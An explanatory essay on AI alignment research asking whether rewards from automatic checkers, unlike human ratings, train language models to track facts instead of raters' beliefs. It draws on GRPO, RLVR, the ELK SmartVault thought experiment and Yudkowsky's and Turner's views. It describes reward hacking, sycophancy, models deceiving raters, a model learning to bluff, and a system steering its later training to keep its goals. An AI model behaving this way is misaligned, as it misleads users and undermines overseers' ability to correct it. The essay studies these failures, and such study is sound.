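# The argument that rewards checked against reality favour truth-tracking over approval-seeking

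## Rewards from people, rewards from checkers, and two kinds of learner

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first adjust its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. For several years most rewards came from people who compared answers, or from a second model that predicted what those people would prefer. Since late 2024 developers have also relied heavily on checkers, which are automatic procedures that compute a reward from a model's answer without a person judging that answer. A checker may compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or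 pass a proof to proof-checking software. Many papers call checkers "verifiers".

People can reward only what looks right to them. When raters share a false belief, an answer that repeats it gets more reward than one that corrects it, so a model can get full reward by predicting its raters' judgments without tracking the facts. A unit test's result doesn't depend on what a rater believes, so many people expected rewards from checkers to favour models whose answers follow the facts. Whether they do depends on how a reward changes a model, and on what "following the facts" means when the alternative gives the same answers nearly all the time.

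### How a reward changes a model

Training adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer, which the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The notation $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ stands for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $o$ in reply to question $q$. The policy gives probabilities because the model can answer the same question differently each time. If it tries a hard problem sixteen times, it may get four right and twelve wrong.

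An answer key offers no hint about which of the billions of parameters to change. Policy-gradient methods get round this by working on the probabilities. For any output that the model has just produced, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that this output becomes more probable. The update takes a step in that direction, scaled by a number $A$, the advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than some baseline:

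$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

A positive advantage makes the output more probable next time and a negative one makes it less probable. An advantage of zero changes nothing.

The baseline can come from a second network, the value model, which learns to forecast the reward. The widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) works this way, and it is expensive, because the value model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. For each question GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores all of them, and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

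$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model produces sixteen outputs, and each gets reward 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. If four are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a mistaken one. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and adds a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler or KL term) for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

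When all sixteen outputs earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the small constant in the denominator that prevents the formula from dividing zero by zero.

Apart from the KL penalty, GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group of answers. If some of a model's sixteen answers to a question come from working out the facts and the rest from working out what a rater would think, and both methods lead to the same answer, the rewards are equal and the update favours neither method. Training can favour one method over the other only on questions where they give different answers, and which one it favours depends on who or what does the scoring.

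### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model $r_\phi$, itself a neural network, then learns to give the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher number than the rejected answer $y_r$, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

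where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns the gap between the two numbers into the probability that the judge prefers $y_c$. The policy then trains against the reward model's numbers. A fact can influence such a reward only by a long route. It has to leave a trace in something the judge sees, and the trace has to change the judge's mind before the vote. The term "human-rated reward" covers direct judgements and also the reward model's forecasts of them, since a forecast of an opinion inherits the opinion's errors.

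Sometimes another model rates answers in place of a person. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o to rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness for its preference data. The truthfulness score records how true an answer looked to GPT-4o, so the facts still affect the reward only through a reader's impression.

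The same recipe introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function $v(x, y)$ that returns a fixed amount if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. (The developers set the amount to 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further.) On roughly 15,000 mathematics problems, half of them school word problems and half from a harder competition-style set, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with a stored one. On another 15,000 prompts, small functions checked whether the text obeyed a constraint in the instruction. Training on these checked rewards alone gave better results than adding the reward model's scores, which seemed mostly to introduce noise.

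Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through two cases. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, writes out its steps and puts 77 in a box. The checker finds the boxed number by pattern matching, compares it with the correct answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1. In the second, the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The checker runs the model's code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and tests whether it returns 0, 1 and 55. A common rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

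Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the group first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", or RLGT. They dropped the name because it fits only part of the method. An arithmetic problem has one true answer, which the checker can store, but a programming task has many correct solutions, and tests can pass or fail a solution without anyone having written down a correct one. The new name is also a weaker claim, whether or not anyone intended that. "Ground truth" describes how the reward relates to the facts, while "verifiable" describes only a procedure, which may check very little. Three assertions about a Fibonacci function, for example, check only three of its values.

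RLVR became famous through *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with sixteen outputs per question and no prior training on human demonstrations. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for format. Accuracy was checked by answer matching and, for code, by test cases, while the format score rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right markers. Over training, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

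The developers give two engineering reasons for keeping neural reward models out of this. They had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, meaning that the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls, or that the policy earns reward by bypassing the task. They also say that retraining reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. Neither reason concerns honesty or raters with false beliefs, so it would be a mistake to read R1's success as the result of a search for truthful models.

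DeepSeek still used a reward model to train the finished R1 on general queries, which have no answer key. This model learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by the earlier DeepSeek-V3 with the order of the answers shuffled. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the developers used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. A released model described as trained by RLVR has therefore often learned from preferences as well, so it is hard to tell which kind of reward made it truthful or flattering. Knowing that a model was trained with GRPO doesn't resolve this, because the algorithm works with either kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, arguing that comparing answers within a group suits a scorer that itself learned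 from comparisons.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment that shows what is wrong with training on human judgement, even when the humans are careful. The report came out nearly three years before RLVR was named, and it sets out the approach of the Alignment Research Center, a research group concerned with controlling advanced AI systems.

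An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The actions are too intricate for people to follow, but people can judge whether the forecast footage looks good, so the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve. Footage can look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or fed the camera a false picture. When there has been a swap or a false picture, the predictor still forecasts the reassuring footage correctly, and it could hardly do so unless its internal state somehow reflected the fake or the tampering. The owners would like to get that information from the predictor.

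So they attach a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes, where people are confident about what happened, and hope it will still answer correctly in scenes that people cannot judge. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two very different reporters.

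One kind of learner, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal representation of the scene into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports "in the room", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The other kind, the human simulator, ignores most of the internal state. It uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who had seen them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera so that the footage still shows it. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

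In the simple training scenes the people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Nothing in the data favours one over the other, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

Labelling mistakes break the tie in favour of the simulator. The labels come from people who looked at footage, so a reporter that simulates people looking at footage is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". If the training set has 10,000 scenes and a clever trick has fooled the labellers in 40 of them, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches 9,960 and is penalised for the 40 answers it got right. Similarly, when a policy is trained with GRPO and a group of answers to one of those 40 questions contains both the true answer and the mistaken one, the mistaken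 one gets the positive advantage. This holds for systematic mistakes, which can be predicted from what the labeller saw. Unpredictable mistakes, such as a slip of the mouse, penalise both reporters equally.

Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn, training can clearly tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They regard labelling errors as the easier half of the problem. One could, for instance, penalise only the answers that a person confidently finds worse than an alternative, train a critic to point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that lead training to favour the simulator. They worry more about the tie, which would remain even with perfect labels.

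They also consider the remedy that checked rewards later seemed to offer. If the designers had scenes in which human observers could not tell what happened, and knew the real outcome some other way, they could reward the reporter on that outcome, which would favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, and they construct counterexamples to each proposal for better labels that they examine. But the direction of the effect is clear enough, and the hopes for checked rewards are based on it.

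The comparison between a chatbot and the SmartVault is looser because a chatbot has no separate predictor with a reporter attached. A single network holds the information and writes the answer. As with the SmartVault, though, the network may contain information both about how things are and about what its raters think, and an answer can draw on either.

### Telling the learners apart

The state of the world is $w$, and the true answer to a question is $T(w)$. The evaluators see evidence $e$ and then believe the answer is $B(e)$. A question is disputed when this belief is false, that is, when $B(e) \neq T(w)$.

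A *truth-tracker* is a learner whose answers vary with the facts, even where its evaluators are mistaken. It can still be wrong. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator is the truth-tracker, and it answers wrongly if a thief deceives the predictor along with everyone else. A truth-tracker's answers must follow $T(w)$ as far as the model has information about $w$, as much on disputed questions as on easy ones.

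A *human-belief simulator* is a learner that gives the answer, $B(e)$, that its human evaluators would believe after seeing the evidence available to them. On undisputed questions, $B(e)$ and $T(w)$ are the same, so the learner can look good for a long time.

*Approval-seeking* is producing what evaluators will rate highly. If evaluators reward only agreement with their own beliefs, an approval-seeker and a human-belief simulator give identical answers. Real raters also reward confidence, length, politeness and being told they were right, so the highest-rated answer may be one that the rater, on reflection, does not quite believe. These definitions don't depend on motive, so a simulator need not aim to please people. It may have learned to reason from the evidence people have, in roughly the way people do, because that was the easiest thing to learn.

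The two learners agree on most questions, so counting right answers will not tell them apart. A counterfactual test will, because it checks whether a learner's answer would change if the fact changed but the evidence seen by humans stayed the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions to the SmartVault problem, describes the test using two worlds with identical camera footage. The diamond is safe in the first world, but in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

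Several entrants proposed turning this into a training method by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center found a simple way for that to fail. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and choose more or less arbitrarily among the stories that fit the footage. Its answers then differ between worlds with identical footage but still give no information about the diamond. To be informative, the answers have to change in the right direction when the facts change.

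Philosophers had already worked out what "changing with the fact" should mean. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick tried to explain what knowledge has that a merely true belief lacks. Becker and Black, introducing a volume of essays on the idea, give its simple form, which is that someone knows that p only if they would not believe p if it were false. This condition is called sensitivity, and they find earlier versions of it in Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman. According to Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (2020), Nozick added a second condition, adherence, which requires that the person believe p in nearby situations where it is true. The reporter that answers at random fails both conditions, because it sometimes reports that the diamond is safe when it is gone, and sometimes that it is gone when it is safe.

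Nozick's sensitivity condition alone would not rule out the human simulator, however, because it concerns only the *closest* situations in which p is false. On an ordinary day, the closest situation in which the diamond is gone is one in which a thief took it in plain view, the camera showed an empty pedestal, and the simulator, like any person watching, answered "no". The simulator is ruled out by the extra clause about holding the human evidence fixed, which comes from the SmartVault and restricts the comparison to situations where the evidence misleads.

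Barrington offers thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory, which is far from settled as an account of knowledge. That matters less here because sorting learners requires only a notion of an answer depending on a fact, not the claim that such dependence amounts to knowledge. A bigger problem is that the sum of the primes below 20 could not have been anything other than 77, so "what if the fact had been different?" has no obvious sense in mathematics, where developers use checkers most. The natural fix is to vary the question. The primes below 30 add up to 129, so a truth-tracker's answer changes from 77 to 129 when the limit changes from 20 to 30. It answers correctly on every problem of this family within its ability, including any on which the raters' own working contains a mistake, whereas a simulator of those raters reproduces the mistake.

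The test is also useful for learners that are harder to classify than the two reporters, such as a model that is right by luck. A reporter that answers "safe" to every question about the diamond will earn full reward from both human labellers and a flawless checker if the training scenes include no thefts. It is not a truth-tracker, because it would still answer "safe" if the diamond were stolen, whatever the footage showed, and it is not a simulator, because a person who saw an empty pedestal would change their mind. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, a later defence of the tracking idea, places the dependence in the reasons behind a belief, which must be reasons that would not have obtained had the belief been false. This condition suits models well, because many internal processes can produce the same correct answer, and only some of them would have produced a different answer if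 the fact had been different.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a bridge opened in 1912, the person who will rate the conversation believes it was 1913, and the bridge company's records, which were in the model's training text, give 1911. A truth-tracker answers 1911 and a simulator of the rater answers 1913. A model that answers 1912 is showing sycophancy, a form of approval-seeking in which it agrees with the user against the facts, and which researchers have measured in deployed assistants. Its answer would have been right only by luck if the bridge had opened in 1912. If the user scores the conversation, 1912 will probably win approval. If the rater does, 1912 loses to 1913 on accuracy and can win only if the rater values agreeableness or does not check dates. A model might still learn sycophancy, because during training the user's stated opinion is often the best available clue to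 the rater's, particularly when they are the same person. A tendency to agree with users that was rewarded on average would persist in conversations where the two opinions differ.

The last case is a model that simulates very well-informed people. If the evaluators have more cameras, years of study and capable AI assistants, $B(e)$ moves towards $T(w)$ until disputed questions become scarce. A simulator of such people would answer almost everything correctly, which would be good enough for most purposes, but it would still not be a truth-tracker. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault that exploits a fact about transistors beyond human understanding. The simulator would miss the attack, while a translator would report it if the predictor had the information. The counterfactual test could in principle distinguish the two models by asking the same question in two worlds that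 even these evaluators could not tell apart. But the evaluators cannot run this test, because they cannot tell which answer is correct in which world. Something with its own access to the fact would have to grade the answers.

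## The argument that a checked reward selects the truth-tracker

A checker can grade an answer without asking anyone what they believe. When the truth-tracker and the human-belief simulator give different answers, it should therefore reward only the truth-tracker. Over many such questions, training should favour the truth-tracker. People reached versions of this argument while working on different problems: how to get information out of an AI system's internal state, why advanced AI might be catastrophic, and why chatbots had not improved the way game-playing programs had. None of them wrote out every step. Doing so helps separate the steps that are close to mathematics from those that are hopes.

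### Mistakes that a model can learn

Systematic labelling mistakes favour the simulator, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters' mistakes are systematic. Item 20 of his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a learner that fits the ratings faithfully fits the errors too. If every rater believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will mislabel every question on the subject in the same direction. A model needs only a few examples to learn the rule, and it can then apply the rule to questions that no rater has scored.

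Yudkowsky had described how this happens in an earlier piece, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. Someone wants to teach an AI system what a strawberry is. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal. A second user, User2, looks at it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses a button that records a positive example. The designers care about the strawberry, but the training data contain only button presses, and a convincing fake produces the same press. Christiano and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's conclusion that the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". They read him as tentatively optimistic about managing this problem in contemporary systems and pessimistic about sufficiently powerful ones. A checker is appealing because it removes the second user, so that the label depends on the strawberry.

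Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, criticized human ratings for a more practical reason. His August 2024 post *RLHF is just barely RL* discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo learned by playing games and earning reward for winning them. Karpathy imagines that its developers had instead shown people pairs of board positions, collected 100,000 preferences, trained a reward model on these, then trained the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. He expects this would have produced nothing interesting, because people's impressions of a position may be wrong and the program would soon find strange positions that get a high score by accident.

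He thinks language models have both problems. He calls a reward model "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", and a model trained against one for too long may start answering prompts with strings like "The the the the". But only the mistaken impressions matter to whether a checked reward selects the truth-tracker or the simulator. Nobody believes that "The the the the" is a good answer, so a simulator of human belief would never write it. That string comes from hacking the reward model, which is a neural network. A checked reward might fix either problem, and people who recommend checkers often don't say which one they mean.

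Karpathy thinks human ratings have some use. People find it easier to pick the best of several poems than to write one, so their choices can teach a model things that their own writing could not. A reward model that is good enough to catch fabrications can also teach a model to avoid them. This counts against any simple claim that ratings reward falsehood. Ratings reward the truth on undisputed questions, which are the majority.

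In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton contrast "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action before seeing its consequences, with "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. An expert could score a health assistant's advice by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would use the patient's resting heart rate and hours of sleep afterwards. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually limits performance because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. In GRPO, for instance, if raters score an excellent answer below its group's average, the update makes that answer less likely.

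Silver and Sutton also give a historical version of the argument. An agent that had learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to God, and 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that cannot do the same to become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, which would make it a human-belief simulator that reproduces the beliefs of a whole civilisation rather than one person.

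### The argument in six premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reward depends on the fact and not on anyone's belief about it.
2. Training contains disputed questions.
3. The simulator loses reward on the disputed questions.
4. Training shifts weight to whatever earns more reward.
5. A truth-tracker is within the model's reach.
6. Whatever wins on the checked questions also governs the model's answers to the others.

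If all six premises hold, training yields a model whose answers follow the facts even where nobody checks them. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that the model follows the facts on the kinds of question that a checker covers. If humans rate the answers, the argument fails at its first step, because the reward then depends on what the raters believe and favours the simulator on the disputed questions.

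### Facts, beliefs and disputed questions

Almost everyone who favours checkers says that the reward depends on the facts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, describes exact-verification rewards as reliable and says that the policy cannot directly manipulate them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) writes the RLVR reward as an indicator, $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$, of whether the answer $y$ equals the stored answer $y^*$, and describes training on it as maximising expected correctness.

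However, the indicator rewards agreement with $y^*$, which is the same as correctness only if the stored answer is right. If someone writes a wrong answer into the key, the reward reflects that person's belief, and a model that shares the belief gets the full reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes checked rewards as hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", a condition that enthusiasts tend to omit. How closely a checker meets this condition depends on its type. Proof-checking software, for example, comes much closer than three assertions about a Fibonacci function.

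Silver and Sutton's idea of a grounded reward does not quite supply this premise either. Their examples of grounded signals range from error rates and carbon dioxide levels to sales, visits and "likes". A like qualifies because it is a real event that results from what the agent did, but it is also a direct expression of approval. They also include people's reports, such as a user saying that a cake was tasty. That report poses no problem, because the fact in question is the user's experience of the cake. But when a user likes an answer about the date of a battle, the like gives no information about the date. The argument therefore needs the signal to depend on the fact in question, which is a stricter condition than groundedness.

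The need for disputed questions gets much less attention. Christiano and colleagues are explicit about it, since the ground-truth labels they imagine are for scenes that human observers can't judge reliably. Researchers working on RLVR mostly leave it unstated. A careful rater who does the arithmetic in a school word problem will agree with the answer key, so a training set of such problems may contain hardly any disputed questions. Checked rewards can still improve a model a lot on these problems, because many of its answers are plainly wrong and both learners would avoid them. Rising scores on mathematics problems, like those of *DeepSeek-R1*, are therefore weak evidence of which learner training has produced.

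Whether a question is disputed also depends on whom the simulator simulates. Christiano and colleagues consider a case where a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the scene knowing what was done. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A simulator of this observer gets the label wrong, so the operator's labels seem to favour the translator.

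But training could produce a better simulator, one that reasons with human concepts and checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would catch number 9. It would go wrong only where the predictor itself had missed the tampering, and there the translator goes wrong too. The labels would then no longer favour the translator, even though they are better than any observer could have provided. So training has to include questions that would defeat the best simulator the model could become, not just questions that ordinary raters get wrong, and developers have no easy way of knowing whether it does.

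Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* contains the best-known statement of the idea that the simulator loses reward on disputed questions. When a system has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". He mainly means prediction loss, as when a model forecasts the next word and the actual next word is different. In reinforcement learning, a reward has to provide this correction.

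Reality affects the model's parameters only through the number that training uses. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that "the loss function hits back" in a comment quoted by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout. Yudkowsky gives deceiving human raters as one way to do well on a loss function that fails to capture what its designers want. Likewise, if a checker passes a false answer, training does not penalise the model for giving it.

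### From a small gap in reward to a large gap in odds

That training shifts weight to what earns more is the premise people argue about least, and it has the firmest mathematics behind it. The cleanest result concerns natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that takes account of how much each step changes the model's probabilities, and not only its parameters. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the known form of its update, for a policy that has an adjustable number for every action in every situation:

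$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\eta\,Q(a)}}{z}$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p'(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ in a given situation before and after one step, $Q(a)$ is the reward to expect from the action there, $\eta$ is the step size, and $z$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes $z$. Each step therefore multiplies the odds between the two actions by $\exp(\eta \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between their expected rewards. If the gap stays the same, the total effect over many steps is

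$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \exp(\text{strength} \times \text{gap})$$

with the strength being the sum of all the step sizes.

The same formula applies when training includes a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible policy then multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward, and again rescales the results to add up to 1. The reference model acts as a prior and the reward as evidence. A weaker penalty gives the reward more influence, which corresponds to a larger strength.

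An invented example shows how much effect a few questions can have. The evaluators hold false beliefs about 50 of the 1,000 training questions. The truth-tracker always gives the true answer, and the simulator always gives the evaluators' answer. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The total strength of training is 100.

| Source of the labels | Tracker's average reward | Simulator's average reward | Effect on the tracker's odds |
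| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A checker that is always right | 1.00 | 0.95 | multiplied by about 148 |
| The human evaluators | 0.95 | 1.00 | divided by about 148 |
| Either, with no disputed questions | 1.00 | 1.00 | no change |

The gap is 0.05, so the checker multiplies the tracker's odds by $\exp(100 \times 0.05) = e^5 \approx 148$. If the two learners start out equally likely, the tracker ends up with a probability of about 99.3% under the checker and about 0.7% under human labels. The 950 questions on which the evaluators are right do not affect the odds. With 5 disputed questions instead of 50, the checker would multiply the tracker's odds by only about 1.6.

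The example favours the tracker by assuming it is never wrong. Suppose it follows the facts but reasons imperfectly, and answers 97% of the questions correctly. Its lead under the checker shrinks to 0.02, and its odds grow by a factor of about 7.4. If it answers only 93% correctly, the simulator earns more even under the checker, and the tracker's odds shrink by the same factor. The simulator still loses reward on all 50 disputed questions, but it makes up the loss on the others, where the people it imitates are right more often than the tracker. A model early in training could easily be in this position, since recalling what competent people say is often more reliable than a shaky derivation. The third premise therefore has to be read as a claim about whether the tracker or the simulator earns more reward on average over all of training.

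The exact factor of 148 also depends on the method of training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture of several policies in which training adjusts only the weight $w_i$ that each one gets. Under natural gradient the weights obey the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how types spread in a population:

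$$\dot{w}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which policy $i$'s weight changes, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the mixture. Weight concentrates on the policies with the highest reward. The ratio between the weights of two policies with equal reward never changes, which is the case in the table row with no disputed questions.

Ordinary gradient ascent also concentrates the weight on the policies with the highest reward, but at a different pace and without preserving the ratios among them. With two policies, it changes the log odds at a rate of $2 w_1 w_2$ times the gap, so progress slows as either policy becomes rare. In the invented example, starting from even odds, the same total strength would still favour the tracker, but it would multiply the tracker's odds by about 6.4 instead of 148.

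Ties also behave differently under ordinary gradient ascent, which changes each policy's score in proportion to its weight times its lead over the average reward. Suppose no question is disputed, the tracker has 10% of the weight, the simulator has 20%, and a policy that is always wrong has the other 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so the tracker's score rises in proportion to 0.07 and the simulator's to 0.14. The simulator's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. An undisputed training set can therefore favour whichever learner the model already resembled more, as long as there are worse policies to displace.

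A real language model produces all its answers from the same parameters, rather than from an adjustable mix of two complete policies. An update on one question therefore changes its answers to others, sometimes in ways that were never rewarded. The formulas give the direction in which the reward pushes a model, but they do not predict how far a given model will move.

### Whether the tracker is there to be found

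The formula multiplies the starting odds, so they affect the result. If a model starts out a thousand times more likely to behave as a simulator than as a tracker, a strength of 100 in the example raises the odds of tracking only to about 1 to 7, and it takes a strength of about 138 to make them even. If the model never behaves as a tracker, reward can't make it one, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model sometimes does. The model must also have, or be able to work out, the information needed for the true answer.

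Silver and Sutton have good evidence that this is possible in some domains. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, and it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. These cases show that a model can reach answers that no rater could have supplied, but in both, a program could score every attempt exactly and with little computation.

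Yudkowsky makes a much more general claim in item 21. He thinks questions such as what the environment is really like have something close to a single answer, and that a simple optimisation process will push a system towards it. If he is right, training will tend to produce a system that tracks the truth, at least in its beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the translator is the simpler program. They imagine a world that runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they talk about the objects they infer from these counts. A translator has to know the exact pattern of cells in each kind of object, and the amount it has to know grows in proportion to the object's size. A simulator needs only the rules by which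 people expect objects to behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the simulator is simpler. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a system which predicts a world with people in it must already model how people think, and a reporter might reuse that model. Both points suggest that the simulator often starts with an advantage, though nobody knows how to measure it for a real model.

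### Questions without a checker

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no checker. The argument applies to those questions only if the disposition that training selects on checked questions also governs answers to unchecked ones, and papers on RLVR seldom argue that it does. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that anchoring the reward in "verifiable truth" pushes a model toward genuine procedural understanding. Its example is nanochat, a language-model project with an optional reinforcement-learning stage that scores final answers to school word problems, and the gain is in mathematical reasoning. A model could make that gain without changing how it answers questions about history.

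Yudkowsky argues that when a system's way of forming beliefs is broken, training repairs it in a simple way that fits with everything else the system predicts. The repaired method should then give better beliefs wherever the system uses it. This is plausible for something as general as checking arithmetic, but it is less clear that training a model to pass programming tests would repair whatever leads it to defer to a user who is wrong about when a bridge opened.

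Karpathy, like Silver and Sutton, hardly relies on the sixth premise, because he would rather extend the supply of objective rewards. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, he asks how anyone would objectively reward a summary, a joke, or the answer to a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, and he regards the problem as hard but not impossible in principle. In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), he calls RLVR the de facto new major stage of training and gives mathematics and code puzzles as examples. But his support for reinforcement learning is qualified. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, published some months before that review, reports his doubts and his interest in a wide range of simulated environments, where a model could test its decisions and go beyond guessing how a person might respond.

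Silver and Sutton think that the world already has plenty of usable signals. They would let a neural network combine these signals to suit each user's goal, and use the user's satisfaction to correct the combination. That might well make an assistant more useful, but it also puts a person's opinion above the grounded signals again, so the incentive to seek approval returns wherever the user is mistaken. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that correcting rewards by trial and error does not guarantee perfect alignment.

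If checks don't cover everything, a model can follow the facts where its answers are checked and follow its raters everywhere else without losing any reward. In the invented example, none of the 1,000 questions would count against such a model.

### Accuracy before honesty

In item 21, Yudkowsky uses "reality hits back" to separate beliefs from goals, not to reassure readers. Training corrects a wrong belief because it produces wrong predictions, but it does not correct a goal that matches the loss function on every training case and differs from what the designers wanted everywhere else. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced people who could land on the Moon and whose aims had drifted away from having as many descendants as possible. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

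For checked rewards, this means that the argument supports accuracy before it supports honesty. An accurate model gives true answers, while an honest one gives the answers it believes are true, even when another answer would score higher. A checker evaluates only the answer, so it gives the same reward to a model disposed to report what it has found and to one that reports the truth because the truth scores on this type of question. The two models behave differently once a falsehood scores higher. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports one such case, in which rewarding an unverifiable verdict taught a model to bluff, although a simple classifier could still recover the truth from the model's internal activations. So a model can have the accurate belief that Yudkowsky expects training to produce and still give a false answer.

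Turner thinks Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals rests on a mistake about what rewards do. In his account, a reward "chisels cognition", changing the computations inside the system rather than describing a goal that the system adopts more or less faithfully. The useful question is which computations each reward strengthens. He sees no separate tendency for alignment to break down outside training. If a system that seemed to care about bananas turns out to care about fruit in general, then it never had the cognition its developers wanted. He also argues, while granting that the case is not conclusive, that a system that comes to care about bananas early on will have reason to steer its later training to keep caring about them.

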